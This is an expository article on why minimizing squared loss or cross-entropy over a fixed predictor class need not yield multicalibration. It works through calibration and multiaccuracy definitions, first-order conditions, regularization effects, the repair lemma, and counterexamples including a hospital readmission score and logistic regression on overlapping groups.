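# Multicalibration and loss minimization: why minimizing one loss over a fixed class of predictors may not give multicalibration

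## What multicalibration asks for and what training minimizes

A model that predicts probabilities is multicalibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies at each predicted value within every group in some large collection. Ordinary training instead picks, from a fixed class of candidates, the model with the lowest average loss on the data. The two criteria often lead to similar models, but low loss does not guarantee multicalibration, so anyone who relies on a trained model's probabilities for particular groups needs to know when low loss is enough.

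Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration in research on algorithmic fairness. Their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), also gave an algorithm that corrects a trained predictor until it is multicalibrated. They were concerned with bias that a learning algorithm adds while analysing data, rather than bias already in the data. In their example, a lender's algorithm finds that members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay. It focuses on the rest of the population, where there is more to gain, and gives everyone in the community the same low probability. That probability may be right on average, but the members who would have repaid still lose out. Multicalibration protects them if a reasonably simple rule can identify them from the data.

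### Predictions, losses and classes

In binary prediction, each case is a pair (x, y). The input x holds the recorded facts about the case, such as a patient's age and medical history, and the label y is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. A predictor is a function f that gives each input a number f(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that y is 1. The true conditional probability is f*(x) = E[y | x], where E denotes an average over the population, so f*(x) is the share of cases with input x that have y = 1. Nobody observes f*, because a patient who returned to hospital has the label 1 whether the probability of returning was 20% or 90%.

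A loss turns a prediction v and a label y into a penalty. The two most familiar are:

- squared loss: (y − v)²
- cross-entropy: −y log v − (1 − y) log(1 − v)

Squared loss and cross-entropy are both proper losses, which means that if the label is 1 with probability p, the expected loss is lowest at v = p. For squared loss, the expected loss is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which equals p(1 − p) + (v − p)². Only the second term depends on v, and it is zero at v = p. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the expected loss is −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), which is zero exactly when v = p. Absolute error, |y − v|, is not proper. Its expected value is p + v(1 − 2p), which is linear in v, so when p is 0.3 the expected loss is lowest at v = 0 rather than at v = 0.3.

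The same reasoning applies at every x, so f* has the lowest expected loss of all functions under any proper loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) starts from this fact and from the obstacle that no one can search over all functions. Training instead searches a fixed class of predictors, such as all logistic regressions on a given set of features or all neural networks of a given size. A loss minimizer is a member of the class whose expected loss is the lowest in the class, or within a stated ε of the lowest. Real training only approximates this, because it uses the average loss on a sample and the optimizer may stop before reaching the minimum.

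For squared loss there is a neat account of what the ideal delivers. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, split the expected loss of any predictor in two:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[(y − f*(x))²]

The last term is the randomness that remains even when f* is known, and it does not depend on f. The term before it is the excess loss. So minimizing squared loss over a class finds the member closest to f* in average squared distance. We cannot tell from the loss alone how close that member is. Gopalan and Hu point out that a large loss can mean either that outcomes are nearly coin flips or that they follow a pattern too complex for the class.

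### Calibration, and what it averages away

Someone who reads a score of 0.6 wants to know what the number means. A predictor is calibrated if, among the inputs with prediction v, the label is 1 a fraction v of the time. The inputs that share a prediction form a level set, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averages the departures over level sets:

ECE(f) = Σ_v P(f(x) = v) · |E[y | f(x) = v] − v|

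Take an invented hospital that wants the probability that a discharged patient will return within 30 days. Its score looks at one fact only: patients with an earlier hospital stay in the past year get 0.6, and the rest get 0.2. The hospital cares about two groups, patients over 65 and patients with diabetes, and these overlap. Its last 1,000 patients look like this:

| Patients | Score 0.2: number | Score 0.2: returned | Score 0.6: number | Score 0.6: returned |
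|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 with diabetes | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Over 65 only | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Diabetes only | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Neither | 200 | 20 | 200 | 140 |
| All | 500 | 100 | 500 | 300 |

Exactly 20% of the patients with score 0.2 returned, and exactly 60% of those with score 0.6 did, so the ECE is zero. But the 200 patients over 65 with diabetes returned 40% of the time regardless of score, so the score doesn't help predict which of them returned. Calibration doesn't reveal this because it averages over everyone with the same score. At score 0.2, older diabetic patients returned more often than predicted and patients who were neither over 65 nor diabetic returned less often, so the errors cancel.

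The score's squared loss of 0.200 does not reveal a problem either. If the return rate in each cell of the table is the true probability for everyone in that cell, 0.188 of this loss is irreducible and only 0.012 is excess.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

An auditor is a function c, with values between −1 and 1, used to check a predictor f within groups. The test is whether c correlates with the residual y − f(x). The simplest auditor equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it.

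If the auditors depend on x alone, the requirement is multiaccuracy:

|E[c(x) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every auditor c in the class

For a group, this compares the average prediction with the average outcome. With the hospital's score, the two averages are equal in both groups. The predictions for the 400 patients over 65 add up to 160, and 160 of those patients returned. The figures for diabetic patients are the same.

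Multicalibration allows the auditor to depend on the prediction too:

|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every auditor c in the class

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. An auditor can now equal 1 for patients over 65 with score 0.2 and 0 for everyone else. The score predicts that 40 of these 200 patients will return, but 60 did, so the expectation is (60 − 40)/1,000 = 0.02. Among patients over 65 with score 0.6, 100 returned against a predicted 120. These two errors cancel under multiaccuracy because it sums them.

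So the hospital's score is calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. The stronger conditions imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition under which multicalibration implies both a small ECE and multiaccuracy, as long as the whole population counts as one of the groups. Calibration or multiaccuracy alone implies the weakest condition, which is that the average prediction matches the average outcome.

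How strict multicalibration is depends on the collection of auditors. If someone finds, after seeing the outcomes, a set of people who did much better than predicted, the learning algorithm may have overlooked them or they may have been lucky. Calibration on every conceivable set would require f* itself, which cannot be learned from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore required calibration only on sets that a limited computation can identify from the data, such as those defined by conjunctions of four attributes or decision trees of bounded depth. If the auditors are too simple, multicalibration is a very weak requirement. In an example from Casacuberta and colleagues, x is a string of k random bits and y is their parity (1 if the number of ones is odd, 0 if it is even). The constant prediction 1/2 is then perfectly multicalibrated for all groups defined by conjunctions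 of fewer than k bits, even though the true probability for every input is 0 or 1.

### Several ways to add up the error

Many papers state multicalibration error as a sum over level sets. For a group with indicator g(x), equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the sum is

Σ_v P(f(x) = v) · |E[g(x)(y − v) | f(x) = v]|

and the error of the predictor is the largest such sum over all groups. For the hospital's patients over 65 it is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

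This agrees with the auditor form if the auditors may depend on the prediction in any way. Gopalan and Hu prove it for ECE, and the argument carries over to a group. The auditor equals g(x) at predictions where the group's average outcome is above the prediction, and −g(x) where it is below. Every term then counts as positive, so the correlation equals the sum. If each auditor can pick out only one prediction value, γ bounds each level set separately, which is a weaker guarantee. With 100 level sets, a bound of 0.001 on each still allows a total of 0.1.

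*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) derives the common variants from different classes of functions of the prediction: arbitrary functions give ECE, indicators of intervals give binned ECE, and functions with slope at most 1 give "smooth" calibration error. The smooth version has the advantage of not jumping when a prediction moves from 0.6 to 0.5999.

Papers differ in which quantity they bound. *Omnipredictors* (2021) asks for a small error on average over level sets, because a sample says little about a level set that hardly ever occurs. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, square the error in each level set before averaging, and *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) also uses a squared error. The same flaw in the hospital's score can therefore appear under quite different numbers:

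| Measure, for patients over 65 | Value |
|---|---|
| Gap between return rate and score, within the group | 0.10 |
| Absolute errors, summed over level sets | 0.04 |
| Worst single level set | 0.02 |
| Squared errors, averaged over level sets | 0.0016 |

Globus-Harris and colleagues show that the absolute sum is at least the squared average and at most the square root of that average. A reported squared average of 0.0016 is compatible with an absolute sum of 0.04. A reader comparing two papers that use different measures has to convert first, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) does with earlier guarantees.

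Every version built on level sets also needs those sets to be large enough to estimate a return rate. A neural network may give each patient a slightly different probability, and a level set of one patient has a return rate of either 0 or 1. The usual remedy is discretization, which means rounding the predictions to a grid such as 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on.

### What γ permits in a small group

For an auditor that marks a group, or the part of a group with one score, the expectation equals the share of the population it marks times the average bias there, and γ limits that product. At score 0.2, there are half as many older diabetic patients as patients over 65, but the bias against them is twice as large (0.20 compared with 0.10), so the expectation is 0.02 for both auditors.

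Since no bias can exceed 1, a bound of γ = 0.1 does not limit the bias on a group that holds under 10% of the population. Suppose 8% of patients have kidney disease, the score gives all of them 0, and all of them return. The group's share times its bias is 0.08, which is below 0.1, so the predictor passes. Protecting small groups requires a much smaller γ, such as 0.0001 to guarantee a bias of at most 0.05 in any slice that holds 0.2% of the population.

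Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, call this a shortcoming of the usual definitions, which a predictor can satisfy while being badly calibrated on minority groups. The 2017 definition was stricter. It allowed at most a fraction α of each group's members to be set aside, and among the remaining members with prediction v, the average true probability had to be within α of v, however small the group's share of the population. Checking this requires enough data from each group, so the original learning algorithm assumes a minimum group size.

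Haghtalab and colleagues also offer a compromise, with a tolerance of ε times the square root of the group's share. At ε = 0.1, a group of 4% whose members all have the same score can have a bias of at most 0.5, while the flat bound allows any bias. Under the compromise, only groups of 1% or less have no limit on their bias. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) weight groups in roughly this way when they measure error on real data in *Measuring multi-calibration*.

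### The true probabilities satisfy both aims

The predictor f* is multicalibrated with respect to any auditor c. At any given x, c(x, f*(x)) is a fixed number and the residual y − f*(x) averages to zero by the definition of f*, so the expectation in the definition of multicalibration is zero. Since f* also has the lowest expected squared loss and cross-entropy, minimizing either loss over a class that contains f* gives f*, and so gives multicalibration.

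The classes used in practice seldom contain f*. The hospital's score belongs to a small class of predictors that depend only on whether a patient had an earlier stay, so each predictor is a pair of numbers. The pair (0.2, 0.6) has the lowest squared loss in the class, 0.20. The class also contains the constant prediction 0.4, which is multicalibrated for both groups because 40% of patients returned overall, among those over 65 and among those with diabetes. Its loss is 0.24, so minimizing loss over the class will not select it. The best predictor in a class may therefore not be multicalibrated, even though the true probabilities both minimize the loss and are multicalibrated.

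## What a loss minimum over a fixed class guarantees, and how it can be miscalibrated

The hospital's score has the lowest squared loss of any predictor that uses only earlier stays, but it is still wrong for older diabetic patients. Minimizing the loss does guarantee that no small change to a model's weights would lower it further. For linear and logistic regression, this condition amounts to multiaccuracy for the model's input features, but not to calibration.

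### Squared loss and linear models

Take a fixed list of features c₁(x), …, c_m(x) with values between −1 and 1, one of which is the constant 1. A linear model predicts a weighted sum of them, f(x) = w₁c₁(x) + … + w_m c_m(x). Changing the weight of feature j by t changes the prediction by t·c_j(x), and the expected squared loss becomes

E[(y − f(x) − t·c_j(x))²] = E[(y − f(x))²] − 2t·E[c_j(x)(y − f(x))] + t²·E[c_j(x)²]

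For small t the last term is negligible next to the middle one. If E[c_j(x)(y − f(x))] is positive, a small increase in the weight therefore lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a small decrease does. Neither is possible at the minimum, so

E[c_j(x)(y − f(x))] = 0 for every j

This is multiaccuracy with γ = 0 and the features as auditors. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also describes multiaccuracy as the first-order condition for a linear combination, and notes that gradient boosting or coordinate ascent is enough to reach it.

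Real training stops a little short of the minimum, but the same expansion still bounds the bias. If b is the bias E[c_j(x)(y − f(x))], the best choice of t lowers the loss by b²/E[c_j(x)²], which is at least b². A model whose loss is within ε of the lowest in the class therefore has a bias of at most √ε on each feature. If ε is 0.0001, no bias exceeds 0.01. These results hold for the distribution over which the expectations are taken, so a model fitted to a sample satisfies the conditions on that sample, but only approximately on new cases.

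If a feature is the indicator of a group, the condition makes the group's average prediction equal its average outcome. The constant feature does the same for the whole population. The condition also holds for any weighted sum of the features, because zero correlation with each feature implies zero correlation with the sum, but it may not hold for their products. Suppose the hospital adds one indicator for patients over 65 and another for patients with diabetes. The new minimizer will be right on average for each group, but not necessarily for the patients in both groups, whose indicator is the product of the two. To guarantee that, the hospital would have to add the product as a feature.

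A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so E[f(x)(y − f(x))] = 0 also holds. This rules out one kind of miscalibration, where every prediction is too far from the average by the same factor. It still allows curved errors, such as predictions that are too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

### The same condition for logistic regression

A linear model can predict a probability below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by applying the weighted sum to the log-odds. It computes t = w₁c₁(x) + … + w_m c_m(x) and predicts f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In terms of t, the cross-entropy loss is

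ln(1 + e^t) − yt

For y = 0 this is −ln(1 − f(x)), and for y = 1 it is −ln f(x). The derivative of the loss with respect to t is e^t/(1 + e^t) − y, which is the prediction minus the label. By the chain rule, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to w_j is E[(f(x) − y)c_j(x)]. Setting this to zero gives the same condition as before.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases with one family of losses. Each loss has the form g(t) − yt, where t is the weighted sum and g is the integral of an increasing function g′ that turns t into a prediction. With g(t) = t²/2, this is half the squared loss, apart from a term that does not depend on t. With g(t) = ln(1 + e^t), it is cross-entropy. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weight on feature j is always E[(g′(t) − y)c_j(x)], so the largest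 entry of the gradient, in absolute value, is the multiaccuracy error. The multiaccuracy error of a logistic regression can therefore be read from its gradient during training.

The loss has to match the function that produces the predictions. Squared loss is also proper, but if we use it to fit a logistic model, the derivative picks up a factor f(x)(1 − f(x)), and the condition at the minimum becomes E[c_j(x)·f(x)(1 − f(x))·(y − f(x))] = 0. Residuals then get little weight where f(x) is near 0 or 1, so the average prediction in a group can differ from the average outcome. Similarly, clipping a linear regression's predictions to [0, 1] never raises the squared loss, but may undo the multiaccuracy. Gopalan, Hu and their co-authors suggest alternating between clipping and refitting until the predictions are both within [0, 1] and multiaccurate.

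Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, find that multiaccuracy on its own is rather weak. If some yes-or-no rule among the auditors guesses the label wrongly 10% of the time, rounding the predictions of a perfectly multiaccurate predictor to 0 or 1 gives the wrong label at most 20% of the time. When the best rule is wrong 25% of the time, the bound reaches 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. For that case they construct a multiaccurate predictor for which no function of the outputs has any correlation with the label. A least-squares minimizer can't be quite this bad if its predictions vary at all, because its conditions make the covariance between predictions and labels equal to the variance of the predictions.

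### Retraining the last layer of a network

The last layer of a neural network classifier is a logistic regression on the previous layer's outputs. Retraining only the last layer with cross-entropy therefore gives multiaccuracy for those outputs, a result that Błasiok and colleagues credit to Kim, Ghorbani and Zou. Training the whole network also gives this multiaccuracy on the training data, if training brings the last layer's gradient to zero and there is no penalty on the weights.

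Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, retrained the last two layers of a network as a baseline for their correction method. The network had been trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to classify faces as male or female. On a second collection of photographs, it misclassified 23.1% of the women and 0.7% of the men. Retraining the two layers on images from that collection lowered the error rate for women to 11.2% and raised it for men to 1.9%. These are classification errors rather than multiaccuracy errors, and some of the gain probably came from the new data, but the results suggest that retraining a network's last layers can remove a good part of its bias on a group.

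One concern is that the guarantee covers only what the last-layer features represent, so a group they do not encode gets no protection. A network trained to tell men from women may not keep information about skin colour, since the task gives little need for it. Kim and colleagues tested this by running their correction method on different sets of features. On a balanced set of faces, the error for dark-skinned women was 12.5% with features from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images, 13.6% with the classifier's last-layer features and 17.0% with those from the layer before. These results are consistent with the concern but don't establish it, because the test set held only about 90 dark-skinned women and the highest and lowest error rates differ by about four people.

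### What a penalty does to the guarantee

Most software adds a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)·Σ w_j² to the cross-entropy, which adds λw_j to the derivative for feature j. At the new minimum,

E[c_j(x)(y − f(x))] = λw_j

The bias is no longer zero and has the same sign as the weight. If members of a group have a higher risk, the model gives the group's indicator a positive weight that is too small, so it predicts too few events in the group.

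A common default is λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. Multiplying both sides by n then shows that the predictions for a group's members in the training data add up to w_j fewer events than occurred. With a weight of 1, the shortfall is one event, whatever the size of the dataset. This is negligible in a group of 5,000, but in a group of 20 it makes the average prediction 5 percentage points too low. Software usually leaves the constant feature out of the penalty, so the average prediction over the whole population stays correct, and checking only that average will not reveal the problem.

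With an L1 penalty, α·Σ|w_j|, the person training the model can choose the tolerance in advance, because Gopalan and colleagues prove that the minimizer is multiaccurate with γ = α. The bias is exactly α in size for a feature with a nonzero weight and at most α for a feature with zero weight. The L2 bias depends on the fitted weights, which are not known in advance, but it can be bounded. All-zero weights have a cross-entropy of ln 2, so the L2 penalty at the minimum is at most ln 2, and the bias is at most √(2λ ln 2). This bound is loose, and equals about 0.037 when λ is 0.001.

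### A minimizer that is wrong at every value

None of these conditions involves the predictor's level sets. A small example shows the consequence. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the true probabilities be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. The class consists of the predictors a + bx, so the features are the constant 1 and x.

The two conditions determine the minimizer. The average residual must be zero and x averages zero, so a is the overall rate, 0.3. The residual must also be uncorrelated with x, so b is the average of xy divided by the average of x². The average of xy is (0.7 − 0.1)/3 = 0.2 and the average of x² is 2/3, so b = 0.2/(2/3) = 0.3.

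| x | True probability | Minimizer, 0.3 + 0.3x | Constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Squared loss | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |

The minimizer makes a different prediction for each of the three inputs, so we can compare each prediction with the true probability at its input. The predictions are too low by 0.1, too high by 0.2 and too low by 0.1, which gives a calibration error of 0.4/3, or about 0.133. For example, the event happens one time in ten both when the minimizer predicts 0 and when it predicts 0.3. Yet the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate for its two features, because the errors sum to zero and so do the errors multiplied by x.

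The constant 0.3 is the only perfectly calibrated predictor in the class. Any other line gives three different predictions at these points, so it would be calibrated only if each prediction equaled the true probability at its point. This is impossible because the true probabilities do not lie on a line.

To see why the constant loses, let r(x) be the actual rate among the inputs that share x's prediction. The squared loss then splits into a calibration part and a part that measures how much outcomes still vary among inputs with the same prediction:

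E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − r(x))²] + E[(y − r(x))²]

For the minimizer the two parts are 0.02 and 0.13, and for the constant they are 0 and 0.21. The minimizer's sloped line separates the high-risk input from the other two, which makes the second part 0.08 lower than the constant's and the first only 0.02 higher. A calibrated predictor that made the same separation would have a lower total loss, but no straight line can do this, so the lowest total in the class comes with some miscalibration.

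Changing the loss or the class changes the errors but need not remove them. Logistic regression on the same three points predicts about 0.04, 0.22 and 0.64, with a calibration error of 0.078. This is better than the least-squares line but still wrong at every value. Squared loss selects the member of a class with the smallest average squared distance from f*, while cross-entropy selects the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) notes. In general, neither choice minimizes the average absolute error. In the three-point example, the line with the smallest absolute error predicts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. It is exactly right at two of the three inputs and has a calibration error of 0.1, but least squares does not select it because its squared loss, 0.16, is not the lowest. The gap between the smallest absolute error in a class and the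 error of the loss minimizer can be much wider than this. If some member of a class has an average absolute error of 0.01, the natural guarantee for the cross-entropy minimizer is only of the order of √0.01 = 0.1, even under extra assumptions.

### Logistic regression on two overlapping groups

In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues give an example that may look less contrived than the three-point one, which fits a straight line to probabilities that jump from 0.1 to 0.7. Their example uses ordinary logistic regression with a single continuous feature. Half the cases have y = 0, with x uniform between −3 and 1. The other half have y = 1, with x uniform between −1 and 3. The label is always 0 when x is below −1 and always 1 when x is above 1. Between −1 and 1, the two labels are equally common at every x, so the true probability that y = 1 is 0.5.

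By symmetry, the best logistic regression has no intercept, so it predicts f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−bx)) for some slope b. The first-order condition requires E[x·f(x)] to equal E[xy], which is 0.5 because half the cases have y = 1 and their average x is 1. Solving this numerically gives b ≈ 1.45.

| x | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
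| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The miscalibration is worst around x = 1, where the prediction is 0.81. The true probability is 0.5 just below that point, so the prediction is 0.31 too high. The true probability is 1 just above it, so the prediction is 0.19 too low. As a result, the event has an even chance when the prediction is 0.80 but is certain when the prediction is 0.82. The calibration error over the whole population is about 0.118.

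As before, the class contains a calibrated predictor, the constant 0.5, which has a slope of zero. Its cross-entropy is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted model and 0.347 for the true probabilities. Giving up the slope would increase the loss far more than the miscalibration does, so the constant is a poor choice for anyone who wants useful predictions.

The example also shows that multiaccuracy guarantees little when there are few features. The model is right on average over the population, and its residual is uncorrelated with x. But among the cases with x above 0, which are half of the population, the event happens 75% of the time and the average prediction is 80%. The first-order conditions don't rule out this error because the group's indicator is not a weighted sum of 1 and x.

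### Is logistic regression calibrated by default?

Many practitioners believe that logistic regression is calibrated, usually because it minimizes a proper loss. Scikit-learn's developers wrote in older versions of the Python library's user guide, under *Probability calibration*, that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". Błasiok and colleagues quote this claim and reject it as a general statement, using the overlapping groups as a counterexample.

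Logistic regression searches only functions whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, which the argument does not take into account. If the true log-odds have that form, the minimizer is f* and the belief is correct. This happens, for example, when a single feature is normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in both. The log-odds are then the difference of two quadratics whose squared terms cancel, leaving a linear function. If the variances differ, the squared terms do not cancel and the log-odds are not linear. They are not linear in the example above either, because the distributions are uniform and the true log-odds jump from minus infinity to zero to plus infinity.

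The developers have since changed the guide. The version 1.4 guide still said "by default" but gave a different reason, that the logit is the canonical link for the log loss, which leads to what the guide calls the balance property, another name for the first-order condition. The current scikit-learn guide says only that logistic regression is "more likely" to be well calibrated. It limits the balance property to models fitted without a penalty and explains that the data in its illustration come from a linear mechanism that suits the model. It also warns that a worse calibrated model can have a lower squared loss if it separates cases better, as with the three points above. In August 2026, an official scikit-learn example still gave the old reason, crediting the good calibration of logistic regression to "the use of the log-loss", though with the hedges "very often" and "properly regularized".

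With enough well-chosen features, the true log-odds may be close to a weighted sum of those features, and logistic regression will then be close to calibrated. But whether the log-odds are close to such a sum depends on the data, and minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Recalibrating a model after training can introduce the same error. Platt scaling, a standard correction, fits a logistic regression with the model's score s as its only feature. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that no choice of its two parameters gives the identity function, so it can miscalibrate scores that were already calibrated. Suppose s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and perfectly calibrated. The Platt curve that minimizes cross-entropy is then roughly 1/(1 + e^(−5.2(s − 0.5))). It changes a score of 0 to 0.07 and a score of 0.75 to 0.79, and raises the calibration error from zero to nearly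 0.03. Applying the correction to the log-odds of s avoids this, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then leave the score unchanged. Beta calibration, a variant with three parameters, also includes the identity.

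## Why a calibrated minimizer can still fail on groups

A loss minimizer that happens to be calibrated avoids the errors of the last section, but it can still be wrong within groups. The hospital's score is one such minimizer. It ignores age and diabetes, but giving the model the group as a feature doesn't always fix the problem.

### A group feature that gets no weight

Let a and g be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1. For example, a could be the result of a medical test, and g = 1 could mean that the patient belongs to a group for which the test is less informative.

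| a | g | True probability | Best function of a | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Among predictors that depend only on a, the one that minimizes both squared loss and cross-entropy predicts 0.3 and 0.7, the average outcomes at the two test results. This predictor is calibrated. It is also unbiased on the group, where the average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5. But for members of the group, it is 0.1 too low when it predicts 0.3 and 0.1 too high when it predicts 0.7. These errors occur because a positive test raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.6 inside the group and from 0.2 to 0.8 outside it, and the predictor averages the risks inside and outside the group at each test result.

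Suppose we add g as a second feature in a linear regression. The first-order conditions require the residual to average zero over everyone, over people with a = 1 and over people with g = 1. The predictor in the table already meets all three, because its errors cancel in each set. The minimizer is unique here, so the coefficient on g is 0. Logistic regression has the same conditions and gives the same result. An analyst who sees the zero coefficient might well conclude that group membership doesn't matter.

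The true probability is f* = 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.2g − 0.4ag, which includes a product term, ag, that the model lacks. If the model had that term, the class would contain f*, and minimizing the loss would find it. Without the term, whether the class contains any perfectly multicalibrated predictor depends on the groups. If the only groups are g = 0 and g = 1, the constant 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated, but its squared loss is 0.25, higher than the minimizer's 0.21. If a = 0 and a = 1 are also groups, the only perfectly multicalibrated predictor is f*, which is not in the class.

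A weaker test than full multicalibration can detect the error. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan and colleagues use auditors that multiply a group's indicator by the prediction. If the residual is uncorrelated with such an auditor, the average squared prediction in the group cannot exceed the average squared true probability, which rules out one kind of overconfidence. In the example these averages are 0.29 and 0.26, so the predictor fails the test, with a correlation of −0.01.

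### The repair lemma

When an auditor finds a bias, we can use the same auditor to improve the predictor. Let c be an auditor with values between −1 and 1, and let

β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

be the bias it finds in f. The repair step replaces f(x) by h(x) = f(x) + βc(x, f(x)), clipped to [0, 1]. The repair lemma states that the squared loss of h is at most the squared loss of f minus β².

The proof expands the square, as the last section did for a single feature. Writing c for c(x, f(x)) and f for f(x), the loss before clipping is

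E[(y − f − βc)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2β·E[c(y − f)] + β²·E[c²]

The expectation in the middle term is β, so that term equals −2β². The last term is at most β², because c² never exceeds 1. Together they lower the loss by at least β². Clipping cannot raise the loss, because moving a prediction from outside [0, 1] to the nearest end brings it closer to both possible labels. In their paper on neural networks, Błasiok and colleagues note that essentially every earlier boosting-style algorithm for multicalibration relies on this observation.

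In the two-feature example, the auditor c is 1 for group members with prediction 0.3, −1 for group members with prediction 0.7, and 0 outside the group. Half the population belongs to the group and each member contributes 0.1, so β = 0.05. The lemma guarantees a cut of 0.0025. The actual cut is larger, 0.00375, because c is 0 for half the population, which makes E[c²] only 0.5. The best step size is β/E[c²] = 0.1.

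| Step size | Predictions in the group | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.21000 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.20625 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20500 |

The remaining excess loss of 0.005 comes from people outside the group, whose predictions this auditor does not change. An auditor that also marks them, with the signs reversed, finds a bias of 0.1, and one repair with it gives f*.

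For cross-entropy, we can make the repair on the log-odds instead. The second derivative of ln(1 + e^t) is at most 1/4, so adding 4βc to the log-odds lowers the expected loss by at least 2β². In the example, this bound is 0.005, and the loss actually falls by about 0.008. Błasiok and colleagues extend the lemma to other proper losses under mild regularity conditions.

So every violation of multicalibration yields a predictor with a lower loss than f. If f is an exact minimizer over its class, that predictor must lie outside the class, so f can fail only for auditors whose repairs lie outside it. If f's squared loss is instead within ε of the lowest in the class, the last section's bound of √ε on the bias holds for every auditor whose repair stays in the class.

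In the example, the repaired predictor lies outside the class. The repair raises the predictions for group members with a negative test and lowers them for members with a positive test, while a model that is additive in a and g can only shift the whole group in one direction. The same limit applies to a model that is additive on the log-odds scale. More generally, Błasiok and colleagues point out that linear models cannot express conditions such as "x is in the group and the prediction is 0.1", which repairs for multicalibration need. Repeating the repairs until no auditor finds a bias gives a multicalibrated predictor with a lower loss than the minimizer's, but this predictor may no longer belong to the class.

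The lemma also limits how large a violation can be. No predictor has a lower squared loss than f*, so no auditor can find a bias larger than the square root of the excess loss. The minimizer in the example has an excess loss of 0.01, so the bias can be at most 0.1, and the auditor covering the whole population finds a bias of exactly that size. This bound is hard to use in practice because we seldom know the excess loss.

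### An example with no limit on the error

The two-feature errors are only 0.1, but such errors can grow without limit when we estimate a ratio. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) studies importance weights, the ratios R(x)/P(x) of how often x occurs in observed data R to how often it occurs in a reference distribution P. A medical researcher could use these weights to notice conditions that have become more common than expected.

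MaxEnt, a standard method, takes a collection of sets and picks the distribution closest to P in Kullback–Leibler divergence among those that give each set its observed frequency. The result is P multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of set indicators, so MaxEnt is equivalent to fitting a log-linear model by maximum likelihood. Matching the frequencies is the first-order condition for maximizing the likelihood, and it makes the importance weights (the ratios of the fitted distribution to P) multiaccurate.

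In the counterexample, x is a pair of bits and P is uniform. In the observed data, 01 and 10 each appear three-eighths of the time, 11 appears a quarter of the time, and 00 never appears. Each set fixes the value of one bit. Each bit equals 1 in five-eighths of the observed cases, and MaxEnt returns the distribution in which the bits are independent and each equals 1 with probability five-eighths.

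The original example is about weights, but we can turn it into label prediction by drawing half the cases from P with label 0 and half from R with label 1. The last two columns below show the true probability of label 1 and the probability predicted by the best logistic regression on the two bits.

| x | True weight | MaxEnt weight | True probability | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.31 |
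| 01 or 10 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Among the cases whose first bit is 1, the MaxEnt weights average 1.25 under P, which is correct, but their order within that set is wrong. Someone using these weights to find inputs that are more common than expected would flag 11, whose frequency has not changed, and miss 01 and 10. Logistic regression leads to the same mistake.

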